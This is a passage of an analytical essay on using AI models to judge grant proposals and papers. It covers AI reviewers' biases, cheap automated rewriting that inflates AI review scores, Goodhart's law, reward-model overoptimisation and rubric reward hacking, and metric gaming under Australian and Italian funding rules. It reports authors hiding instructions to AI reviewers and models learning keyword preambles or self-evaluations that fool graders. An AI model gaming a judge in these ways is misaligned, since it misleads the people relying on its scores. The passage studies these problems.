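Human reviewers reward prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced the acceptance rate for authors at top institutions. Howell and colleagues didn't have human reviewers score their own ten papers, so they can't say whether the model's bias was larger than a person's. They also tested only one model, which is now well out of date, and used published papers that were unlikely to be rejected. They expect the penalty to be at least as large for weaker papers, but didn't test this.

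Anonymising should be easier with an AI judge than with a person, because the judge sees only the text that the funder provides, but removing the names may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, even though the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. Earlier drafts and press coverage had probably put the titles and names into that data. The model stopped recognising the papers only after Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. A new proposal is harder to recognise, unless it builds on an applicant's well-known earlier work. Anonymising also leaves any confident wording in the text that the judge reads.

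### Topic

Nobody can test a preference for certain topics in the same way, because changing a paper's topic also changes its science. Thelwall therefore compared the words in higher-scoring and lower-scoring articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. He scored the articles with two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and averaged five scores per article.

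Both models tended to score research on viruses, genes and cells higher than research based on patients or questionnaires. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of the lower-scoring half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%. Many of these patterns also appeared within single journals, so differences between journals can't fully explain them. Thelwall does not conclude that the models are biased against questionnaires, because the questionnaire studies may have been weaker on average. Human experts in the REF also gave lower scores to education and qualitative research, and it is hard to say whether that was bias.

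He learns more by comparing the models with each other. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to virus research, and Gemma 3 to machine learning. If each article has a correct score, the two models can't both be right on average for both topics, so at least one must be biased. Some of the gap may arise because GPT-OSS-120B spread its scores more widely, with journal averages from 2.21 to 2.69 stars, against 2.46 to 2.84 for Gemma 3. A model with a wider spread will seem to favour any topic that both models rate highly, such as viruses. But the order of the words most associated with high scores also differed. "Gut" ranked 140th for Gemma 3 and outside the top 1,000 for GPT-OSS-120B.

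Topic words can also reveal where a study was done. In two of the 15 journals, abstracts mentioning Romania or Saudi Arabia were significantly more common among the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored low. The method can't show whether the low scores were due to the country or to the quality of the studies. A funder that removed applicants' names and universities would still leave such words in place.

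### Novelty

A judge can also go wrong by paying too little attention to part of the content. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang et al., 2025) compared AI and human reviews of 676 papers that ICLR had rejected. It sorted each strength or weakness by subject, such as novelty, clarity or validity (whether the work was sound and rigorous), and measured how often the AI and human reviews of a paper raised the same subjects. The measure runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

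Shin and colleagues found that AI reviewers often praised a paper's novelty and hardly ever criticised it. The pattern was similar in all eight models, whatever their size. Three of the models each scored 0.95 on weaknesses in validity and 0.66 on novelty as a strength, but on novelty as a weakness two of them scored 0.12 and the third 0.01. The models also recommended accepting most of the papers they reviewed, although the conference had rejected every one. The strictest model recommended rejecting only 28%.

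One likely reason is that a model reading a single paper has little besides the authors' account to judge it by. Most authors say their work is new, and a reviewer who doesn't look up earlier research may repeat the claim. Shin and colleagues suggest that models need outside information, such as comparable earlier work, to do better.

An AI reviewer's silence about novelty is not always a mistake. Human reviewers also have trouble with novel work, as the earlier evidence on grant panels showed, so some of the complaints they made and the models did not may have been wrong. Shin and colleagues compared only which subjects reviewers raised and did not check who was right. An AI reviewer that seldom calls work unoriginal could even treat unusual ideas more favorably than a human panel would.

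In a test described in *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025), language models gave papers the highest novelty score whether experts had scored them high or low. If an AI judge gives all of a funder's 1,000 proposals full marks for originality, those marks can't affect the ranking, however much weight the official criteria give them. A sound but routine proposal would then beat a slightly less polished one with a new idea, even though the funder's records would show that the judge had assessed both for originality.

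AI reviews of grant proposals show a related imbalance. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, made controlled changes to aspects of six UK engineering proposals, such as the funding, the timeline or the team's competence. The AI feedback was largely valid but leaned towards checking compliance. Six proposals are too few to show how common this is. A funder could accept this emphasis if the AI judge only checked compliance and people decided which ideas were worth pursuing.

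Shin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may be better critics, especially when they can search the literature. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues designed a system that extracts a paper's claims, retrieves related work and compares the two before assessing novelty. They evaluated it on 182 ICLR submissions. This is more promising than asking a model for its opinion of one paper, though a search is less useful when an idea is so unfamiliar that it has no obvious predecessors.

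Human reviewers reward familiar ideas too. According to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), proposals written with AI assistance did better at the US National Institutes of Health, where human reviewers assess them, and tended to resemble work the agency had already funded. This is a correlation, and applicants who use AI may differ from others in many ways. Still, it suggests that keeping human reviewers does not guarantee that unconventional proposals will be selected.

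### Automated rewriting

Authors don't need to know which features a judge rewards if a language model can find them. This makes the rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, mentioned at the start, more worrying than tests of a single feature. They took 60 ICLR 2026 papers and tried every combination of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across these 24 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. Each rewrite cost about $0.25 and involved no new experiments or human checking.

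Not all of this rise came from surface features. The rewriting models mostly changed style, adding emphatic words such as "robust" and "consistent" and hedges such as "may" and "suggests". The hedges probably don't explain the gain, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that heavy hedging lowers scores. Some edits were more substantial, and Baumann and colleagues describe most of these as invented interpretations that the results didn't support. A judge that rewards such additions has failed to check a false claim, which is arguably worse than preferring a certain style.

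The rewritten papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues used a program to measure how similar the abstracts and introductions of each pair of papers were in meaning and language. Average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. Some convergence in style is unsurprising, since the same few models rewrote all the papers. The measure doesn't show whether readers would also find the ideas more alike. If everyone wrote for the same judge, authors who present their work unconventionally would lose the most.

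Hatzel and colleagues tried to repeat the finding with stricter controls. They used 984 papers from the shared review system of the main conferences on language technology, about a third of which had been rejected. A model reviewed and edited each paper over ten rounds. When it was told to make only superficial changes, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score, 42% with the same score and 22% with a lower one.

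The 36% figure is easy to misread because 27% of the papers also gained when the model rescored them without edits. A better measure is the share of papers that gained minus the share that lost, which was 14 percentage points for the edited papers and -1 point for the unedited ones. Superficial editing therefore had a real but small effect. The effect was larger for rejected papers, of which 42% gained and 19% lost, and whose authors would have the most reason to try such editing.

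Hatzel and colleagues tried instructions modelled on those of Baumann and colleagues, minus the parts that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. The effect was too small to meet the study's threshold for significance. Letting the model invent evidence didn't help much either, perhaps because it rarely did so, or because the changes made the papers inconsistent. These results suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the models and instructions. Hatzel and colleagues used one medium-sized model as both editor and reviewer, whereas Baumann and colleagues used several larger ones.

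The edited papers may simply have been better written. Hatzel and colleagues point out that many of the successful edits reorganised or clarified the text, and that no human reviewers read the papers before and after editing. If human scores rose by the same amount, the judge would have been responding to clarity much as people do. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewrites served the AI reviewer's preferences and that nobody checked them for errors. Having human reviewers score both versions would do much to settle the dispute.

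Baumann and colleagues tried two rewriting models, and the newer one, GPT-5.4, was more effective than GPT-5.1. So although newer models may be harder to fool as judges, progress could help authors just as much. Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

### When AI judges agree with each other

In the same study, the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores. Hatzel and colleagues report that human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only about 0.14 with each other in the same data, so the AI reviewers agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The AI reviewers agreed among themselves much more, with a correlation of 0.49.

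The AI reviewers also agreed in what they wrote. Their reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. They also repeated themselves across papers, and Claude used one stock phrase in its reviews of 21.7% of them. The difference was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 actually received. A detection program labelled about a fifth of these as AI-written. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if they were fully AI-written and 0.467 otherwise.

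Baumann and colleagues then used those real reviews to see whose scores better predicted acceptance. They took 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The test somewhat favours the human reviewers, because papers had about four reviews each and people wrote most of them, so the human averages probably drew on more reviews and contained less noise. The people making the decisions could also have given less weight to reviews they suspected were AI-written. The conference's decisions are also only a proxy for merit.

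Baumann and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data are likely to share errors, a problem known as monoculture, whereas scattered human errors partly cancel out. They accept that human decisions depend heavily on who happens to review a paper, which is why someone who favours AI judges could see their agreement as a strength.

A short calculation shows what is at stake. If reviewers' scores correlate with each other at *r*, the share of the variation in the average of *k* scores that comes from what they have in common is

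*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The share of variance in an average score that reflects what the reviewers have in common is 39% for four human reviewers with *r* = 0.14 and 79% for four AI reviewers with *r* = 0.49. A funder that averaged four AI scores would therefore get a much more stable ranking than one that averaged four human scores. But the common part includes any shared preference for confident wording, so an applicant who rewrote a proposal to suit that preference could expect to raise all four AI scores at once.

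## What happens when a score is optimised

Once a funder starts paying for the proposals its AI judge scores highest, applicants have a reason to raise their scores, and the funded proposals are no longer a typical sample of proposals. Both changes can weaken the link between score and merit, even if nobody cheats.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

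### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The regressional form arises whenever a score is imperfect. If a score is merit plus random error, the 40 highest-scoring proposals out of 1,000 will tend to be both good and lucky, so most would score lower if they were scored again. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. But discounting every score by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged, so a funder would choose the same 40 proposals, with more realistic expectations of them.

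In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the score into a range where it no longer tracks merit as it did. Suppose that papers with more robustness checks, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions, have usually been sounder, and that the judge learned this from papers with up to ten checks. A paper with 60 checks is far outside that range, and the checks after the tenth may add nothing useful. The number of checks may also no longer be a sign of care, because ten used to take weeks and an AI agent can now produce 60 in an afternoon.

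The causal form arises when the funder itself interferes with the link between score and merit. Careful teams tend to write clear research plans, so clarity is a useful sign of care. If the funder runs a workshop that teaches every applicant to write clear plans, scores rise and the proposals become easier to read, but the research is no more careful. Clarity also stops distinguishing careful teams from careless ones. The workshop may still be worthwhile, as long as the funder doesn't take the higher scores as evidence of better science.

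In the adversarial form, other people use what they know about the score to pursue their own goals. An applicant might run a proposal through a rewriting model until a copy of the judge approves it, or hide instructions to the judge in the file. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the funder's own incentive creates the problem. They call these cobra effects, after a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a funder that gave points for preliminary data could encourage even honest applicants to run small pilot studies that are genuine but useless.

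### How much merit a score buys

The regressional form can be calculated exactly if merit and score both follow bell curves. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and let *r* be the correlation between them. A proposal with score *s* then has an expected merit of *rs*. The top 10% of scores begin 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Their mean is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by the share funded, 0.1755/0.10, or 1.755. The average merit of the funded proposals is therefore

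1.755*r* standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation *r* | Average merit of funded proposals | Share of them in the true top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 56% |

Even the weakest of these scores is better than a lottery, which would give an average merit of 0 and put 10% of the winners in the true top tenth. If a judge with *r* = 0.2 costs almost nothing to run and the alternative is chance, a funder should use it. But at *r* = 0.5, which would be a good result for most of the judges described so far, two-thirds of the grants still go to proposals outside the true top tenth. Funding only the top 4%, as our funder does, raises the multiplier from 1.755 to about 2.15, so a stricter cut-off increases the winners' average merit at any positive *r*.

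Suppose that *r* starts at 0.5 and applicants learn to polish their proposals for the judge. If polishing adds the same number of points to every proposal, the order stays the same and the only loss is the time spent polishing. More realistically, some applicants gain much more than others. At *r* = 0.5, merit accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores. If unequal polishing doubles that variance and is unrelated to merit, merit's share falls to an eighth and *r* falls to √(1/8), or 0.35. The winners' average merit then drops from 0.88 to 0.62, a loss of 29%. Funding the top 26% instead of the top 10% under the old score would lower the average by about as much. If *r* fell to 0.2, the loss would be 60%.

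The funder would need a separate measure of merit to notice this decline. It chooses winners by score, so their scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean whatever *r* is. The loss would be smaller if the strongest teams polished most, since polish would then carry some information about merit.

With bell curves, a higher score always means higher expected merit, but errors with more extreme values can break this rule. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than merit does, score and merit are negatively correlated among the top scores. The danger is greater for citation counts, which are enormous for a few papers, than for a scale of 1 to 6, which limits how large an error can be. An extremely high citation count may be better evidence of notoriety than of quality, as with the retracted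 paper on vaccines and autism.

### The overoptimisation experiment

In the bell-curve calculation, optimising a score gives diminishing returns but never makes things worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that with real reward models it can. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It compared pairs of answers to ordinary requests, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

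They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model to make it more likely to write answers the proxy scores highly.

They measured how far optimisation had gone using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the optimised system and the original model are to give each answer. It is the average of ln(*p*_new/*p*_old) over the optimised system's answers, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. The distance *d* is its square root. For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is 1.10 for the best of 8 answers, 2.43 for the best of 1,000, and 3.16 for the best of 60,000.

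As *d* increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *R* is the gain in gold score over the original model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, *a* measures the initial benefit of optimising and *b* measures how quickly the proxy becomes less reliable. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

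The first curve has slope *a* − 2*bd*, so it peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gain is *a*²/(4*b*). At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the answers are worse than those of the original model. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gain there is 1.25. Picking the best of 60,000 would raise the winner's proxy score but reduce the gain to 1.16. The second curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

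Gao and colleagues think that the regressional form mostly affects *a* and that the extremal form is mainly responsible for *b*. Bell-shaped errors alone could not have made the gold score fall. The most likely explanation is that optimised answers no longer resembled the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are usually better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

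The model could optimise further against larger proxies before the gold score fell. More training data helped too, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not help, but using four times as much new data did. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from that point worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

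Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the value of data more precisely in a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40%, and doubling the 720,341 pairs behind Scientific Judge would add about 2.5%. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

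All these results concern errors in copying the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between the labels and what people want. For a judge trained on citations, this is the gap between citations and merit, and more citation data would not close it.

### Language models and rubrics as rewards

Gao and colleagues' proxies simply produced a number. Many developers now use a language model that reads an answer and grades it, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a judge's score as

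*J* = *r* + *B* + *ε*,

where *r* here is the true quality of the answer (not a correlation), *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases and *ε* is noise. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without the quality it was meant to stand for, occurs when training increasingly raises *B*. The noise is different each time, so a model can't learn to produce it. But if the judge prefers confident wording, confident wording pays every time.

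The exploits can be crude. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote instructions for an AI agent whose explanations were graded by a judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent start every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. This raised the score without breaking any rules or adding content. The paper also shows the risk of tuning a judge on a small sample. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader.

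Academic writing is vulnerable too. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), language models wrote sections of real academic papers, and AI judges compared them with the sections experts had written. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writing model and the judge. If the expert writing is better, as the paper takes it to be, training models to score well with these judges would make their writing worse.

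The same paper also reports that, after the rubrics were adjusted until they ranked high-quality human sections above AI ones on a set of training papers, they did the same on other papers. So developers can correct a judge's preference, at least when they have good examples of what they want. For a grant judge, those examples would have to be proposals whose merit had been independently established, which are much harder to find than well-written sections. Training a model against the corrected rubric may also expose new weaknesses in it.

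Other remedies change the rubric or the training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step. With ten criteria and three removed each time, there are 120 possible rubrics, and a trick that exploits only one criterion earns nothing on an average of three steps in ten. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, and the two methods can be combined. Neither is likely to remove a bias that affects the judge's scoring on every criterion, such as a general preference for confident prose.

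Using several judges is only a partial remedy. According to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because they share systematic errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, a known bias, did not stop the overoptimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

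Judges also become less reliable when the answers they compare are close in quality. Such comparisons are common in training, where a judge often chooses between several attempts by the same model at the same task. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found about 200% more inconsistency in close comparisons. Asking a judge to write its own rubric first reduced one kind of inconsistency by 16.1% and another by 11.0%, and panels of models improved performance by up to 15%. Human evaluators were also inconsistent on complex tasks, so replacing the judge with people would not remove the problem.

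### Two idea generators

Tong and colleagues directly optimised a score for research when they trained an idea generator, Scientific Thinker, with Scientific Judge as its reward. They trained it to write titles and abstracts for follow-ups to 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. For the reward, they used a small version of Scientific Judge that had scored 77.3% on the main citation test, rather than the best version.

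Tong and colleagues gave the trained generator and the original model the same 200 papers and had three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote on which idea was better. The larger generator, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of the comparisons. A version trained with the same small judge, before that judge had learned from any citation pairs, won 73.0%. On 200 later papers the figures were 83.0% and 70.5%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

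Training the judge on citations therefore helped, but the untrained judge accounts for most of the improvement, 23 of the 31.5 percentage points above an even win rate of 50%. The untrained judge may already have been fairly good at identifying promising research. Alternatively, training against any language model may produce text that other language models rate highly.

The evaluation can't separate these explanations, because the three voters judged which of two papers has the higher citation count, the same question the reward model answered during training. Tong and colleagues defend the voters by showing that their majority vote picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That accuracy is reassuring for real papers, but the trained model's abstracts have been optimised to win this comparison, which is where the extremal form of Goodhart's law would be expected.

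The published examples, from both before and after training, also report successful experiments that nobody had run. Tong and colleagues had asked for abstracts like those of a typical academic paper. One abstract from the trained generator describes a system for financial reasoning that beats its competitors at lower cost. If a judge gives any credit for such claims, training can reward the generator for inventing bigger ones. There are too few published examples to show whether this happened. Tong and colleagues could find out by removing the invented results from both abstracts and repeating the vote.

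The voters' reasons fit the question they were given. One called an idea "better-branded". Another preferred a change to the reward function over a change to the model's earlier training because researchers would find it easier to adopt. Ease of adoption is a sensible basis for predicting citations, but a generator trained on many such verdicts would learn to favour convenient ideas over difficult ones, even when the difficult ones matter more.

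To make their evaluation less circular, Kale and colleagues trained the reward model and the generator on separate sets of papers and left the reward model out of the final evaluation. Their generator receives a research goal and writes four ideas for it. Each idea earns 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5 points, depending on the citation class the reward model predicts. For the evaluation, three OpenAI models compared each new idea with the idea in the paper the goal came from and judged whether the new one was of comparable or greater impact, with instructions to answer no when in doubt.

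| Evaluator | Original model | After imitating real papers | After training on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

With 7,472 goals, the improvement is far too large to be chance, and it appears with all three evaluators. But their acceptance rates differ widely. GPT-4.1 accepted four in five of the trained generator's ideas, while GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, rejected four in five. The majority figure of 51.66% therefore depends mostly on which evaluators Kale and colleagues chose, and it can't be read as the share of ideas that are as good as published ones.

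The reward model may also be weaker than its rank correlation of 0.76 suggests, because the goal alone indicates how busy a field is. Kale and colleagues tested this with simple models based on word frequencies. The best reached 0.51 from the goal alone and 0.55 from the goal and idea together, so the idea added little. During training, all four ideas in a group share one goal, so the reward model can't use the topic to rank them. It could score much lower than 0.76 on this harder task. The same concern applies to Scientific Thinker, whose competing ideas all follow from one paper.

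Kale and colleagues say the trained generator writes more concrete ideas, with clearer components and procedures. Their examples support this, and a researcher might well find such ideas more useful. But although the instructions forbade claims such as "state-of-the-art", one of the trained generator's ideas includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets. The original model's idea for the same goal contains none. One example doesn't establish a trend, but it would be easy to count these phrases in all the ideas before and after training.

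Nobody carried out the ideas from either project, and Kale and colleagues cite human evaluations that found a gap between how good AI-generated ideas seem and their practical value. Both studies are good evidence that training can raise the score other language models give to a research idea, but neither can show where its generator ended up on Gao and colleagues' curve, because there was no gold score to compare with. Locating a generator on that curve would require saving several versions of it during training, then having researchers test a random sample of ideas from each.

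### From models to authors

A scientific community is in some ways like a large model in training, with grants as the reward. The selection calculation applies to anything that varies and is chosen by an imperfect score, whether a person or a model wrote the proposal. Extremal failures require only texts unlike those the judge was trained on, and human authors can produce these too.

The early part of Gao and colleagues' curve applies here too, and it supports using scores. Moderate optimisation against a reasonable proxy improved the answers. Scores could similarly lead authors to add a missing control group or explain their methods properly. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that metrics are useful for both measuring systems and motivating people, though he considers some distortion unavoidable. So evidence that heavy optimisation does harm is not a reason to avoid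 scores altogether.

But a research community has no equivalent of *d*, so nobody can tell whether a field is before or after the peak. Gao and colleagues found that *d* isn't comparable even between their two methods, since reinforcement learning required a much larger *d* than best-of-*n* selection for a similar effect. Substituting years or funding rounds for *d* in their formulas would not give a valid prediction of when a field will decline.

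Authors can also manipulate a score deliberately. They can read the funder's criteria, compare notes with past winners and change tactics when the judge changes. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover this adversarial form, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. But most authors also want their results to be true, whether or not a score rewards that, and they have reputations to protect among colleagues who will read the work itself. A model in training has no such limit unless developers build one into its reward. These differences work in opposite directions, so the laboratory results don't show whether authors would distort a score more or less than a model does.

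Another difference is where new labels come from. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model *k* times during reinforcement learning would add about *bd* ln *k* to the final gold score, if *a* and *b* stay the same. Retraining this way reduces extremal errors but not regressional ones. The calculation relies on a gold standard that doesn't change, but a funder's new scores would come from reviewers who have spent the past year reading proposals written to score well with the AI judge, and their standards may have shifted.

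The clearest difference between a model in training and an applicant used to be how fast they learned. A model can receive thousands of rewards in a day, while an applicant might get one funding decision a year and can't tell which sentence mattered. Rewriting tools remove much of the protection that slow learning gave. An applicant with access to the same judge, or a similar one, can produce 20 versions of a proposal and submit the one that scores highest. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above their mean. Baumann and colleagues paid 25 cents per rewrite, so 20 versions would cost $5. The applicant would be doing best-of-*n* selection, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but without a gold score to show when to stop.

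## What happened when funders and universities rewarded metrics

No research community has worked under AI scores long enough to show how it adapts. The closest evidence comes from governments that tied money or promotion to publication and citation counts. These schemes were not experiments, so it is often hard to separate the metric's effects from what would have happened anyway. The better studies compare people who faced the incentive with similar people who didn't.

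### Australia: money for each paper

In the 1990s the Australian government set aside about 5% of its block grant to universities for research and divided that money by formula. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and the formula counted them from 1995. A refereed article earned the same amount whether it appeared in *Nature* or in a little-read journal. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculates that one article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996. By 2002, after the government had moved much more of its research funding into formulas, an article was worth A$3,307.

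Butler sorted the journals in a large citation database into quartiles by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked how the universities' share of the world's papers in each quartile changed:

| Journal quartile | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited | −2% | +28% |
| Second | −8% | +15% |
| Third | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited | −4% | +100% |

Some Australians considered this good news, because the universities had also published more in the best journals. Others worried about the sharp increase in papers in the weakest ones. Both had a point, since a university that started with 100 papers in each quartile and grew at the later rates would have published 28 more papers in the most-cited journals, but those journals' share of its output would have fallen from 25% to 21%.

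Butler has a fairly good case that the funding rules raised output. Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO were not subject to the formula, and their output did not turn upwards at the same time. University output increased in every broad field. New universities produced less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. But hospitals are not a close match for universities, and reforms in 1988 had just turned many teaching colleges into universities, whose staff were under new pressure to publish.

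The evidence that quality fell is much weaker. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia had dropped from sixth to tenth place among 11 wealthy countries in citation impact, roughly the number of citations per paper relative to other countries. But that drop happened between 1988 and 1993, before the formula counted publications. A government report, the Bureau of Industry Economics' *Australian Science* (1996), had already found declines in 15 of 20 fields between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, and similar overall declines in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. It attributed part of the pattern to weaker research systems catching up. Butler blamed a wider culture of evaluation as well as the formula, an explanation that fits the dates better but is harder to test.

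Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australia's research increased in quantity and improved in quality after the funding change, and concluded that any effect on quality was positive. This is a strong reason to stop citing Australia as proof that counting papers ruins research. It is weaker evidence that counting papers helps, because the improvement could have had other causes. The dispute is mainly about average impact, so Butler's finding about where the extra papers appeared may still hold.

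Norway introduced a formula in 2005 that gave different weights to different kinds of publication, partly to avoid repeating Australia's experience. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) found that output rose, citation impact stayed stable and researchers did not move towards the least-cited journals. This suggests that a better-designed metric can do less harm, although *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the 2016 paper's evidence contradicts its conclusion. Even if that conclusion holds, a comparison of two countries a decade apart could not settle whether better design reduces harm.

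### Italy: promotion by citation threshold

Unlike the Australian formula, which paid universities, Italy's 2010 reform put pressure on individual researchers. Anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor first had to obtain national accreditation. In the sciences, medicine and engineering, this meant passing two of three thresholds: the number of articles, the number of citations and the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The original thresholds were the medians for people who already held the rank, so a candidate had to beat half of those people on two measures. Self-citations counted toward the thresholds. The government had a serious reason for the reform, because critics had long accused Italian universities of appointing favourites.

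Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed 886 scientists in four disciplines from 2002 to 2014. Three of the disciplines had citation thresholds. The fourth, applied economics, had none, and self-citations there did not rise significantly. In managerial engineering, self-citations almost tripled among assistant professors and rose by 91% among associate professors and 43% among full professors. In genetics, they rose by 33% among assistant professors. In all three disciplines with thresholds, self-citation grew most among the less-cited scientists, who had the most reason to worry about meeting them. The comparison with applied economics makes this good causal evidence, but a single comparison discipline is a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect.

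A larger study found a much smaller effect. In *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) examined 15,037 professors in fields with citation thresholds. After adjusting for factors such as how many earlier papers a professor could cite, they estimated that self-citations rose by 9.5% from an average of 1.74 per paper, or about one extra self-citation in every six papers. After allowing for gradual trends, they still found a jump in 2013, soon after the government published the criteria in June 2012.

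The increase depended on what a professor still had to gain:

| Position after the first accreditation round | Increase in self-citation rate |
|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor, not accredited | 15.0% |
| Full professor | 9.9% |
| Assistant professor, accredited for the next rank | 4.2% |
| Associate professor, accredited for the top rank | 3.3% |

Self-citations increased most among academics who had yet to qualify and least among those with nothing left to qualify for. The groups in the middle of the table fit a simple incentive explanation less well. Accredited assistant professors could still seek another promotion, but their increase was less than half that of full professors, who could not. Full professors did have to pass thresholds to sit on the accreditation committees, which may explain some of the difference.

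Abramo and colleagues also looked for extreme cases. Only 22 of 14,259 professors had an exceptionally large increase in self-citation, and 41% had none. The typical response was probably a slightly greater readiness to cite one's own papers, not fraud. Some of the extra citations may have been deserved, if professors had previously been careless about crediting their own work.

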